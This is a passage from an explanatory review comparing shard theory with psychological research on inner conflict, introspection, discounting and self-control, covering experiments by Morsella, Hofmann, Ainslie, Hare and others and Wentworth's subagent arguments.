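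Morsella lists more than 20 tendencies, such as blinking, coughing, scratching an itch and pulling away from pain, and makes the falsifiable prediction that nobody can suppress any of them unconsciously. For example, flashing the word "endure" too briefly for people to see it should not help them tolerate cold water for longer. Finding that it did help would seriously undermine the theory, but finding no effect would provide little support, because psychologists have had difficulty showing that such words affect behaviour at all, as in the failed attempt to make people walk slowly by reminding them of old age.

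Simon van Gaal's group has come closer to a counterexample in other experiments, where stop signals that people couldn't see slowed their key presses. A key press isn't on Morsella's list of tendencies, and people consciously saw the signal to press, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. But it shows that an unseen signal can hold back a voluntary movement, which makes it more plausible that one could also hold back a cough.

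Morsella also cites people with anarchic hand syndrome, who after brain damage have a hand that acts against their stated intentions, for example by tugging at their own shirt. On this theory, this happens because the response systems can no longer influence the hand together. But the damage may also have impaired the mechanisms that select and inhibit movements, which would explain the behaviour without any special role for consciousness.

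In October 2026 Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige judged the evidence for the theory to be mainly taxonomic and behavioural, meaning that most of it comes from sorting familiar conflicts into those people feel and those they don't, and from asking people for ratings. They note that critics have questioned whether skeletal muscle is the dividing line and how encapsulated the systems are. Critics have also asked whether voluntary control evolved to regulate internal states as well as to act on the outside world.

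A decisive experiment would create a conflict confined to functions such as digestion or heart rate, where PRISM predicts that people will feel nothing. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think researchers can't yet run it, because there is no validated way to tell whether someone is aware of an internal bodily state without asking them. Researchers also have little earlier work to draw on, because consciousness studies rarely involve painful or pleasant experiences such as PRISM's central examples, holding a hot plate and holding one's breath. Of the 57 experiments in the relevant part of Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige's review, none clearly involved painful or pleasant experiences, and only 6 did under the loosest definition.

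### Response systems and shards compared

Supramodular interaction theory and shard theory both describe tendencies that press for different actions in one person, but they disagree about almost everything else:

| | Response systems | Shards |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One instrumental system and a few classes of incentive system | Possibly hundreds |
| What unites each one | A concern, such as avoiding injury | A history of similar rewards |
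| Variation between people | Everyone has the same basic systems | Depends on what each person's rewards were |
| When it is active | All the time, whether or not there is a conflict | Mainly in situations like those where it was rewarded |
| Use of other knowledge | Cannot use what other systems know | Ranges from reflexes to shards that query a shared world model |
| How they combine | Through consciousness, which then guides the muscles | Through bids to a planner |

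Shard theory and Morsella's account could partly fit together. Morsella thinks that the incentive systems evolved separately but that each one also learns, so the system that avoids injury can make a person fear things that have caused pain. The food system might likewise have learned a fondness for juice. Other shards would involve several systems. A person's family shard could draw on warmth, food, relief from fear and much else, which share no single bodily concern.

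Shard theory and passive frame theory differ most over planning. In passive frame theory, the contents of consciousness guide only the muscles, and one conscious thought can't directly lead to another. When people seem to reason from thought to thought, unconscious processes must be producing each one. Comparing two imagined futures requires one thought to affect the next, so passive frame theory leaves most of the planner's work to processes it doesn't describe. It does suggest how a simple bid might work. If imagining a result tends to produce the movement that achieves it, a juice shard that brings juice to mind would already be pushing the baby towards the pouch.

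### Hot conflicts and mere dilemmas

Morsella deliberately leaves many of the conflicts that interest shard theorists out of his account. Someone torn between a holiday in Granada and one in Hawaii can easily forget about Hawaii once they have chosen Granada, but someone who has decided to hold their breath can't forget about breathing. Only conflicts like the second, which Morsella calls "hot", come with urges that people can't put aside.

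A person deciding whether to take a job abroad can put the decision out of their mind for an afternoon. In that respect it is more like choosing a holiday than holding one's breath, though it matters far more than a holiday. Morsella concentrates on basic needs because extensive learning and culture complicate everything else. But shard theory is mainly about learned values, so even good evidence about the conflict people feel when holding a hot plate would do little to explain how they weigh career against family.

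However, Morsella expects people to feel some social conflicts, such as when they hold back aggression, affection or disgust, or when something interferes with caring for a child, because these tendencies also use the skeletal muscles. A parent leaving a crying child at a nursery might therefore feel a strong physical urge to turn back, though they felt no such urge when they chose the nursery months earlier. Morsella leaves open whether people have a separate response system for affection or for any other social motive.

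### Predictions each theory could add

Shard theory doesn't explain which conflicts between shards people will feel. The competition could happen entirely outside awareness, or all of it could be conscious. Morsella's theory would predict that people feel a conflict if the shards activate incompatible movements, but not if the shards affect only the pupils or the gut. It would also predict that two shards can't jointly shape an action while the person is unaware of both.

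Morsella's theory doesn't predict which side will win. Morsella and colleagues think the outcome depends on details such as the relative strength of the systems involved, and doubt that general principles will be easy to find. Shard theory offers the general principle that a system's strength should depend on past reward in similar situations. A professional cook who has often been praised for not spilling food should therefore hold on to a hot pan longer in a restaurant kitchen than to an equally hot pan at a campsite. Morsella's theory predicts that the cook will feel the urges to hold on and to let go in both places, but gives no particular reason to expect a difference in how long the cook holds on.

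One experiment could test both predictions. Researchers could reward people for keeping a hand in uncomfortably cold water, always in the same room, and then test them without rewards in that room and in a different one. Shard theory predicts that people will keep the hand in longer in the room where they were rewarded, and a result showing no difference between the rooms would count against it. Morsella's theory predicts that people will feel an urge to pull the hand out in both rooms, because the system that avoids injury cannot take rewards for enduring pain into account. If the urge itself faded only in the room where people had earned rewards, the systems would be less encapsulated than Morsella supposes.

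## What reports of inner conflict can show

Morsella's volunteers felt conflicts that researchers had arranged. *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people feel conflict in ordinary life. People in and around the German city of Würzburg, most of them students, carried BlackBerry devices that signalled them seven times a day for a week. At each signal, they reported whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour. If so, they rated its strength, said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, and rated how much it conflicted with their other goals. The 205 people who supplied usable data answered 92 per cent of the signals and reported 7,827 desires.

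Participants rated 53.2 per cent of these desires as not conflicting with anything and 8.8 per cent as highly conflicting; the other 38 per cent fell in between. They tried to resist 42 per cent of the desires. They acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't resist and 17 per cent of those they did. This gap may overstate the effect of resisting, because people chose which desires to resist. Strong desires were no more likely than weak ones to conflict with a goal, so people weren't simply reporting a conflict whenever they wanted something badly.

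Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, sorted the same reports by subject. Desires for leisure and sleep conflicted most with other goals, and the opposing goals mostly concerned using time well, achievement or health. Work appeared on both sides, since achievement was often a reason not to rest, but people also tried to resist a desire to work and often gave in. This suits the view that any value can oppose any other, and doesn't fit a simple contest between impulse and reason. Desires also varied with the situation. For example, the desire for coffee peaked on Monday mornings and the desire for alcohol on Saturday nights, though a single concern with staying awake could explain the coffee.

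A later study of the same kind, *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, collected 41,461 reports and found a conflict in 33.9 per cent of them. The Würzburg rate works out at nearly the same, 35 per cent (about 3,660 conflicts in 10,558 responses), although the two studies defined conflict differently. Just over half the conflicts in the later study were about getting started on something, most often studying, and a fifth were about resisting a temptation. Questions that begin with desires may miss some of these conflicts, because a student struggling to start an essay may not think of that as wanting anything.

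Wenzel et al. (2026) note in *Beyond Resistance* that people with good self-control aren't necessarily better at resisting desires, but report fewer conflicts. Two people with the same values could therefore feel very different amounts of conflict, depending on how they arrange their lives.

The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Someone who has just reported resisting a cigarette will probably also report a conflict, whatever they felt at the time. Checks of such reports against brain recordings have given mixed results. *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life* (2021) links the reports to a brain response that follows mistakes, but *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict* (2022) found that measures of this type did not predict how people pursue everyday goals.

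### Looking inward for shards

Pope and Turner rely partly on introspection. Turner feels more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them, and attributes this to past rewards for spending time together. Pope and Turner also note that people can't list all their values. Someone may decide that only joy matters, then imagine a world containing nothing but joy and find that they care about other things. On their account, imagining that world activates previously inactive shards. But people can't list every animal they know either, and they think of more when someone mentions a farm. Ordinary memory explains this without a separate farm system, and it could also explain the forgotten values.

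In *Shard Theory*, Udell describes someone who turns down a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish, though the salary would serve their other goals. Udell explains that the person's other shards are blocking the selfish one while they still can. But a unified agent would also turn down the school if it expected the school to change its values. Pope and Turner themselves accept that an urge to eat a donut doesn't prove that someone has a donut shard, because different combinations of shards could produce the same urge.

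Chan sympathised with much of shard theory but reported that it didn't seem to match Chan's inner experience well. Chan suspected that this was part of the disagreement with shard theorists, and was also unsure how to identify a shard in a neural network, or even by looking inward.

Others who have examined their own minds disagree just as much. One forum writer noticed that when people break a diet, the inner voice that scolds them sounds angry, and concluded that most inner conflict is between several emotional parts that use reasoning as a weapon, rather than between emotion and reason. Another writer tried to catch long-term plans as they formed and found only habits picked up from other people. They loved cake but had never thought of ordering one a week ahead, because nobody around them did that. If introspection revealed how values are organised, these people should agree, unless their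 minds are built differently.

### Taking turns or working in parallel

Participants in a LessWrong discussion considered whether conflicting goals work at the same time or take turns. One described having a stack of goals, with at most one in charge at any moment and some of the others watching in case it does something too bad for them. Another, who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for a couple of decades, agreed, arguing that planning uses so much of the brain's higher machinery that a person can plan for only one goal at a time. This participant thought that goals do compete in parallel for attention, but through learned associations and without plans of their own.

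In one example, someone writing a forum comment keeps rewording it because insightful comments have felt good in the past, then feels like closing the page because criticism has felt bad. Each urge is only a response to past outcomes, though it may seem as if two parts of the person are trying to outwit each other.

Other people in the discussion reported experiences that sounded more like scheming. One was trying to save money and felt tempted to buy a pizza very quickly, to avoid noticing the cost. Another described going to bed as a vote in which one voter was tired, one wanted tomorrow to go well and one didn't want tomorrow to come. There was also an objection that people often seek status without admitting it to themselves, which looks like one goal deceiving the rest. The neuroscientist answered that the whole person, rather than the goal, plans such tricks during a few moments of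 focusing on that goal, and then easily forgets.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that several motives can be active at once, and shard theory requires no more than that for most shards, because Pope and Turner don't think most shards plan. The argument for taking turns mainly challenges Udell's claim that large shards negotiate and scheme against each other.

A report of feeling torn can't settle the question, because someone who switched rapidly between two goals would probably describe it the same way. Hofmann's participants could report up to three desires at each signal and reported 1.14 on average. That might mean one desire usually dominates, but participants may also have left some desires out because each extra one meant filling in another questionnaire.

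Interrupting people repeatedly while they make a decision and asking what was just on their mind would be more useful. If they always named a single goal, that would be only weak evidence for taking turns over parallel planning, because people can't report planning they are unaware of. Stronger evidence for parallel planning would be a plan that improved while the person was thinking about something else. For example, the person who is saving money might spend an hour on a budget while a notice on the screen offers half-price pizza if collected before six. If they then found that they had moved a meeting and chosen a route home past the pizzeria, but had never mentioned pizza when interrupted, some part of the mind would seem to have been planning by itself. Nobody in the discussion reported anything like this.

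### A therapy that talks to parts

Internal Family Systems (IFS), a therapy that Richard Schwartz began developing in the 1980s, assumes that everyone's mind contains parts. *Internal Family Systems* (Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene, 2024) describes how IFS divides these into vulnerable parts, called exiles, and protective parts, called managers and firefighters. Clients speak as each part about what it needs and how it was hurt. IFS also posits a "Self", a core consciousness distinct from the parts, with qualities such as compassion and curiosity.

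*Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) describes how clients find parts in a session. The client picks any passing thought, feeling or sensation and notices their attitude towards it. A compassionate attitude is taken as a sign of the Self, and any other attitude as a sign of another part, which the client then explores in the same way. This procedure will almost always find parts, and the number it finds depends on how long the questioning continues. Even doubts about the therapy can be explored this way. In *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet’s New Favorite Therapy*, McAllen (2025) recounts expressing scepticism about IFS in an interview with Schwartz, who asked McAllen to home in on the scepticism.

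*A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of the therapy. The trial randomly assigned 60 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to group IFS or a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and liked them better. Symptoms improved substantially in both groups, and the improvements did not differ significantly. But a trial with 30 people in each group can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations, so one treatment could still be moderately better than the other.

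Other evidence for Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy is thinner. Ally, Veltz and colleagues followed 30 PTSD patients through group IFS, and their symptoms improved. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) treated ten people who had both PTSD and a substance use disorder. Neither study had a comparison group. In 2024 Brownstone and colleagues could cite only three supportive studies, though more than 45,000 therapists in one online directory mentioned using IFS. They also worried that encouraging people with psychosis to divide themselves into parts could make them worse.

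Even if IFS clearly outperformed other treatments, that wouldn't show that its parts exist. Patients also revisit traumatic memories in imagination, learn to be kinder to themselves and meet regularly with a group, and any of these might help. In the study of 30 patients, symptoms tended to improve more in those who gained more self-compassion and became better at stepping back from their thoughts. Other therapies teach both skills without mentioning parts. Picturing parts might also help without accurately describing the mind, just as an exercise some therapists use, picturing worries as leaves floating down a stream, can calm anxious people.

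### Explanations people make up

People are often wrong about why they did something. In a study reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40 per cent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

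Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are feeling and attending to, but doubted that people can observe the processes behind their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction. If introspection has to be direct, a conclusion reached by theorising from evidence isn't introspection. "I want to drop this plate" may be a direct report, but "my fear of injury is fighting my hunger" adds a theory about where the urges come from.

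People can even defend a choice they never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Volunteers detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained the choice, sometimes by mentioning features that only the face they had rejected had, such as earrings.

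People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions have been changed. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two statements in a survey that people had just filled in. Of 160 people, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it. They may have been making up reasons. A shard theorist could reply that people hold values on both sides of many moral questions, and that the altered survey activated the opposing values. We can't tell from the participants' arguments alone which explanation is right.

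Striking examples of made-up explanations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's two halves, to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures, placed so that his left hemisphere received only the image of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere only a snowy scene. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, and he said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

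Many researchers concluded that each half of a split brain has its own awareness. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, and could respond equally well with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded instead that the operation divides perception but leaves a single consciousness. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that one hemisphere can pick up cues from the other's movements, which would make two separate streams of awareness look like one, and the dispute remains open.

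Split-brain patients usually feel like one person in everyday life. If Volz and Gazzaniga are right, a mind can be divided without feeling divided, so feeling unified doesn't rule out separate subsystems. But the findings don't support shards either. The surgery separates the left hemisphere from the right, and there is no reason to think that someone's concern for work is in one hemisphere and their concern for family in the other.

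### When a model becomes true

Describing one's own mind can also change it. In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

A teacher of self-help techniques gave a similar warning on LessWrong, saying that people can make almost any model of the brain come true by thinking and acting as if it were true. The teacher thought it was enough to suppose that several programs can be active at once. The teacher saw a danger in calling them agents, because someone who blames another agent for wanting to surf the internet can feel morally superior and keep the habit. Another commenter replied that talking about "selves" helps some people acknowledge goals they have already disowned.

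A client who talks with an "inner critic" for months may well develop one with a familiar voice and predictable opinions. The client's reports could then be accurate, but they would not show how minds are organised without such practice, because the practice would have helped create the critic.

Reports are still good evidence that people often want incompatible things and that some of these conflicts are unpleasant, because people can describe a feeling without knowing what causes it. But reports don't show how many parts a mind has. The Würzburg participants chose from the 15 kinds of desire and 20 kinds of conflicting goal that the researchers had put on the screen. The number of parts an IFS client finds depends on the questioning, and the person who couldn't decide about bedtime counted three voters. Reports also don't show how the parts are built, since two urges that feel separate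 may come from separate circuits or from one circuit with two inputs.

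## How planning and self-control coordinate competing values

Rishika Bose, a recent cognitive science graduate, argued in 2024 that shard theory describes only part of how people learn. Reward can tie a liking for juice to the places where someone has drunk it. But conscious thought can connect experiences from different situations, which makes values less tied to particular settings than the theory implies. In one example, someone reaches for a carton of juice, then realises that it belongs to a coworker who will be upset to find it gone. In another, a dieter chooses water over juice, then remembers hearing that diets are bad for mental health and decides to relax a little. Bose thinks that most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them, not from their own rewards.

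### Attention and conscious thought

Some things, such as a sudden noise, attract attention by themselves. People can also direct their attention to suit a goal, as a student does when trying to follow a dull lecture. In 2002 Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman proposed that one brain network directs attention according to a person's goals and that another can interrupt it, for example when the student smells smoke. Bose argues that shard theory covers how past reward influences what people notice but leaves out deliberate attention.

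Bose also cites global workspace theory, one of several theories of consciousness. It holds that most processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that attention makes selected information available to all of them. If that is right, a thought about the coworker could affect any value the person has, wherever they acquired it.

Shard theorists have a partial answer, because they count thoughts as context. Remembering the coworker could activate a value that the sight of juice would not. But the theorists don't explain well why the person remembers the coworker at that moment. They say a shard can learn to bring a memory to mind if doing so has led to reward, but Bose doubted that the reward system can control what people are conscious of. An experiment Bose cites suggests the reward system has some influence. In 2016 Brian Anderson and colleagues found that colours that had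 earned people money kept attracting their attention, especially in people whose brains released more dopamine.

A neuroscientist who commented on Bose's essay thought that consciousness also limits what shards can do to each other, because complex predictions about a plan's outcome have to pass through it and so one shard can't hide them from the rest. That would make it hard for large shards to scheme against each other, as Udell suggests they do. Bose agreed, but said that people who are in denial or hold two contradictory views might be exceptions. Mood could have a similar effect, because people who are upset recall bad experiences more easily than good ones. Two values could then draw on different memories without either having its own world model.

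### Why people change their minds as a reward gets closer

As with the earlier choice between $20 and $25, people who would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow often prefer the $505 if both sums are a year further away. Someone who discounted money by the same percentage for each day of delay would not do this, because an extra year of waiting would shrink both amounts in the same proportion. A hyperbolic formula fits better. It values an amount *A* after a delay of *D* days at

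*A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 0.02 a day, the values are:

| Smaller reward due | Value of $500 | Value of $505 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 500 | 495.1 |
| In 365 days | 60.2 | 60.7 |

The two values are equal when the smaller reward is 50 days away. Until then, someone with these preferences will plan to wait for the $505, but afterward they will prefer the smaller reward, even though the offer is the same.

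George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, has studied such reversals since the 1970s. He treats a person as a series of selves over time who want different things and have to bargain with each other. Today's self can't force later selves to be patient. But people may see today's choice as a sign of how they will choose later, in which case giving in today puts more than one reward at risk.

Suppose someone with the same *k* can take $500 now or $560 in a week. The delayed $560 is worth 491.2 to them now, so they take the $500. Now suppose they will also face the same choice in 30 days and again in 60, and expect to do then whatever they do today. Taking the smaller sum each time is worth 500 + 312.5 + 227.3 = 1,039.8. Waiting each time is worth 491.2 + 321.8 + 239.3 = 1,052.4, so they now have a reason to wait. Ainslie calls such a policy a personal rule. It is fragile because a single lapse gives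 the person less reason to believe they will wait next time.

Grouping choices together makes even rats more patient. In 2003, Ainslie and John Monterosso let eight rats choose between getting some sugar water immediately and getting a larger amount after three seconds. The rats were more willing to wait when each choice brought the same reward three times in a row.

Pope and Turner suggest that opportunities for immediate reward activate different shards from opportunities for distant reward. On this view, people may not explicitly discount future rewards, and the discounting formula only summarises what their shards do. But Pope and Turner admit that they can't satisfactorily explain why the two contexts activate different shards, so their account can't predict when someone's preference will switch. Ainslie's account can predict this once the person's *k* has been estimated from a few choices.

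Ainslie's account, like shard theory, includes competing "interests", each a set of behaviours that a particular kind of reward has selected. He attributes impatience mainly to delay, but shard theory implies that resemblance to past rewards should matter too, so banknotes on the table should be more tempting than a bank transfer that would arrive at the same moment.

### Dieters in a scanner

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, looked for the brain activity behind self-control. They scanned 37 dieters, who first rated 50 foods for taste and for health. The dieters then chose between each food and one they had rated neutral on both, knowing that one of their choices would count. The researchers classed 19 as self-controllers, who turned down most of the tasty but unhealthy foods. The other 18 chose by taste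 alone.

In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the main candidate for a common currency, rose with how much people wanted a food. It reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobes, was more active when people resisted temptation than when they gave in. Its activity did not follow the health ratings, so Hare and colleagues concluded that it doesn't hold the rival valuation that McClure and colleagues had proposed. They think it acts through a neighbouring area to increase the weight of health within a single valuation. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* (2014) links the same two regions to how people choose between sooner and later sums of money.

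A planner could plausibly combine bids this way. But part of the result follows from the researchers sorting people into groups by whether health affected their choices. Any brain area that tracks what people choose should then reflect health only in the group whose choices depended on health.

Scholz, Chan and colleagues repeated the study with 80 people in *Can we have a second helping?* (2022). Only six met the original criteria for self-controllers, so the team used a looser criterion that 15 people met. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex again followed how much people wanted each food. It also reflected how healthy the food was in the self-controllers but not in the others. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the original study had not tested for one.

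The evidence for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was weaker. The region was no more active in self-controllers than in the others when they resisted temptation, and if anything less active. Hare and colleagues had measured each person's activity at the single point in the region where the effect was strongest. When Scholz and colleagues did the same, they too found more activity when people resisted than when they gave in. But they found the same pattern in white matter, which consists mostly of nerve fibres and should have no special role in resisting food. The difference disappeared when they averaged activity across the whole region.

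*Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (2021) proposes that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex may instead represent the foods' value itself when people try to choose by a goal other than taste but their ventromedial prefrontal cortex still responds to taste. That would be closer to having two valuations of the same food. In this study, the effects of self-regulation did not last once people stopped focusing on the goal. Shard theorists would expect this if thinking about the goal keeps the value active.

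### Avoiding temptation

In these experiments, people had the tempting food in front of them. Pope and Turner make the more distinctive claim that shards capable of planning act earlier, by keeping a person out of situations that would activate rival shards. They explain the detour round the sweets aisle this way.

*Trait self-control does not predict attentional control* (2019) points out that psychologists used to assume people with good self-control were just better at resisting temptation. In that study, people with higher self-control scores were no better at controlling their attention, so Bose's deliberate attention is probably not their main advantage. They may arrange to be tempted less. In a 2015 study by Michael Ent, Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice, people with higher scores were more likely to choose to work somewhere free of distractions. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht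 (2017) followed 159 students over a university term. Students who reported more temptations during one week made less progress towards their goals, while the effort they put into resisting made no difference.

These are correlations, and people with weak cravings would also report few temptations. An experiment by Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2016) gives better evidence. They asked some students to change their surroundings to make studying easier, for example by putting their phones out of sight, and others to rely on willpower. Over the next week, the students who changed their surroundings were more likely to meet their study goals.

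Habits also explain some of the advantage. *The ‘Operational’ Definition of Self-Control* (2018) argues that reaching a long-term goal often depends as much on starting useful behaviour as on resisting impulses. *Effortless inhibition* (2014) reports that people with better self-control ate fewer unhealthy snacks partly because their snacking habits were weaker, and *Self-control Predicts Exercise Behavior by Force of Habit* (2017) reports a similar result for exercise. According to *Don’t Mind If I Do* (2020), people with good self-control often don't seem to mind doing what they ought to do. The two explanations are compatible. *Evidence inhibitory self‐control moderates effects of habit* (2024) suggests that people who are good at getting started may arrange their surroundings to make the behaviour easier. Someone who leaves running shoes by the door for a month may later go running without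 that reminder.

People do manage their future contexts, and it helps. But, as with the supermarket detour, a unified agent could do this as well as shards could. Even pigeons can do it. In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green gave pigeons a choice between a little food at once and more food after four seconds, and the birds nearly always took the smaller amount. Some time before each choice, the pigeons could peck a key that removed the immediate option. The earlier this opportunity came, the more often they took it. The hyperbolic formula predicts this, because the larger reward is worth more when both are far enough away. This explanation doesn't require a planning shard that foresees what a rival will do.

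People also pass up many chances to commit themselves in advance. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up. Most smokers presumably care about their health, so either that value rarely leads them to plan so far ahead or other values usually outweigh it.

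Commitments that depended on where people made them would be better evidence for shards. Suppose researchers offered people a time lock for their biscuit tin that would start working the next day. If people accepted it more often in a doctor's waiting room than in their own kitchen, delay alone couldn't explain the difference.

People can manage their mental context as well as their surroundings. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a story by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, about getting sleepy while working on a problem. He imagined that a competitor was about to solve it, and an angry wish to frustrate the competitor kept him working for a while. The competitor had never been interested in that sort of problem. Minsky thought the part of his mind concerned with work couldn't switch off sleep directly, so it used anger. He considered this limit useful, since a species that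 could turn off hunger or pain at will would soon die out.

Minsky's story is better evidence for partial independence than the supermarket detour, because the threat made him angry even though he knew it was invented. It is only one anecdote, but people often cry at films they know are fictional.

### Whether planning shards take over

According to Chan's summary, shard theorists also claim that shards capable of planning gradually gain control. For example, a health shard that steers someone away from sweet shops prevents the sweets shard from being rewarded, while the health shard is still rewarded.

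Chan illustrated this with the softmax rule. Suppose the sweets shard bids for a visit to the sweet shop with a strength of 2, and the health shard bids for a walk with a strength of 1. If reward raises the health shard's strength by 0.5 a month and the sweets shard stays the same, the person's choices change as follows:

| Month | Strength of health shard | Strength of sweets shard | Chance of choosing sweets |
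|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 0.7% |

The sweets shard loses nearly all its influence without becoming any weaker.

This depends on the health shard growing without limit. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a shard's strength stops growing once the person fully expects the reward. If the health shard's strength levelled off at 3, the person would still choose sweets 27 per cent of the time. It is also unclear what rewards the health shard when someone walks past a shop. They might feel relief or pride, but then the theory needs an explanation of where those rewards come from.

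Avoiding a trigger doesn't weaken the response to it either. Renewal experiments show that old responses return in their old settings. Responses can also grow during abstinence. In 2001 Jeffrey Grimm and colleagues found that rats responded more and more strongly to cocaine cues over the first two months without the drug. A planning shard may therefore keep a competing shard inactive for long periods and still be overridden by it when the person meets the temptation. Bose objected more simply that if conscious plans were certain to override cravings, people wouldn't need to diet.

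Chan expects the parts of an agent to become more coherent over time, but thinks shards might merge and reconcile instead of seizing power from each other. If one shard had taken control only by keeping a person out of sweet shops, that person should crave sweets as much as ever on entering one. If the shards had merged into a single preference, perhaps for one good chocolate after dinner, entering the shop should affect the person's cravings much less.

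### Committees, vetoes and deals

In Sotala's model, behavior can be coherent without any one part of the mind taking over. Brain systems bid for and against actions, and bids count for more when the concerns behind them are more important. The heaviest bids come from "protectors", which try to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly. Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. As an adult he agrees to too many requests, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each protector makes up for problems caused by the others, so the overall result is coherent in a way, even though it makes Eric suffer.

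According to Sotala, people change a habit when their mind as a whole is confident that the new behaviour is better, no strong protector objects and they have enough slack to try it. This explains why it is easier to adopt a quicker way of doing chores than to give up tasty food because of a distant health risk. But Sotala says that someone who keeps checking their phone against their better judgement does so because the system as a whole isn't convinced that stopping would be better. If whatever people do counts as the system's judgement, no behaviour could show that the system is incoherent.

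John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offered a more formal argument for subagents in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change. Such a committee can have incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options either way. It might refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one and also refuse the reverse. An indifferent person would make either swap for a penny, but the committee would still refuse. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that aren't circular. Since people's choices often depend on how they reached their present situation, he bet that their minds are closer to a committee than to a single maximiser.

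For example, suppose that a person's concerns for career and family can each veto a change of job, and that they score three jobs like this:

| Job | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Present job | 1 | 2 |
| Better local job | 2 | 3 |
| Job abroad | 3 | 1 |

The person would leave the present job for the better local one, because the family and career scores both rise. But the family concern rules out moving from the present job to the one abroad, and the career concern rules out moving from the job abroad to the better local one.

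Now suppose the person is equally likely to be in the present job with an offer from abroad, or working abroad with an offer of the local job. With the vetoes, the person stays put in both cases, and the average scores are (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for career and (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for family. Without either veto, the person accepts whichever offer comes, and both averages rise, to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 for career and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for family.

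Wentworth used this kind of argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) to reverse his earlier conclusion, crediting a colleague, Nate, with persuading him. Committee members with vetoes can gain by agreeing in advance to give some of them up, though they may have to do so at random to keep the deal fair. If offers from abroad were twice as common as local ones, for instance, the family concern would give up its veto only half the time. After the deal in the example, the person ranks the local job first, the job abroad second and the present job last. This ranking is complete, so the person acts like a single agent with one utility function.

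The argument assumes that the members have the same expectations about future offers and that they will keep the deal. The second assumption is harder for a person to meet. Once the person is abroad and the local offer arrives, the career concern has nothing more to gain by giving way, and nothing outside the person enforces the agreement. Ainslie's successive selves have the same problem.

Readers of *Why Subagents?* pointed out that its result comes from the vetoes, and shard theorists don't say that shards have vetoes. If the person adds the two scores as bids, the local job gets 5, the job abroad 4 and the present job 3. That ranking is complete without a deal. In shard theory, choices become inconsistent when context changes the strength of the bids. If career counts three times as much at the office, the job abroad gets 10 there and the local job gets 9. The person might then accept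 the job abroad at their desk and regret it over dinner with their family.

### Wanting to be consistent

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, points out that this sort of inconsistency bothers people. They don't want to keep changing their minds about which career to pursue or whom to marry, so they try to work out what they want and stick to it. Ruthenis thinks shard theory wouldn't naturally predict this without additional mechanisms. A critic replied that people are too bad at consistency for evolution to have selected strongly for it, and that they may have learned the ideal from their culture, and Ruthenis roughly agreed.

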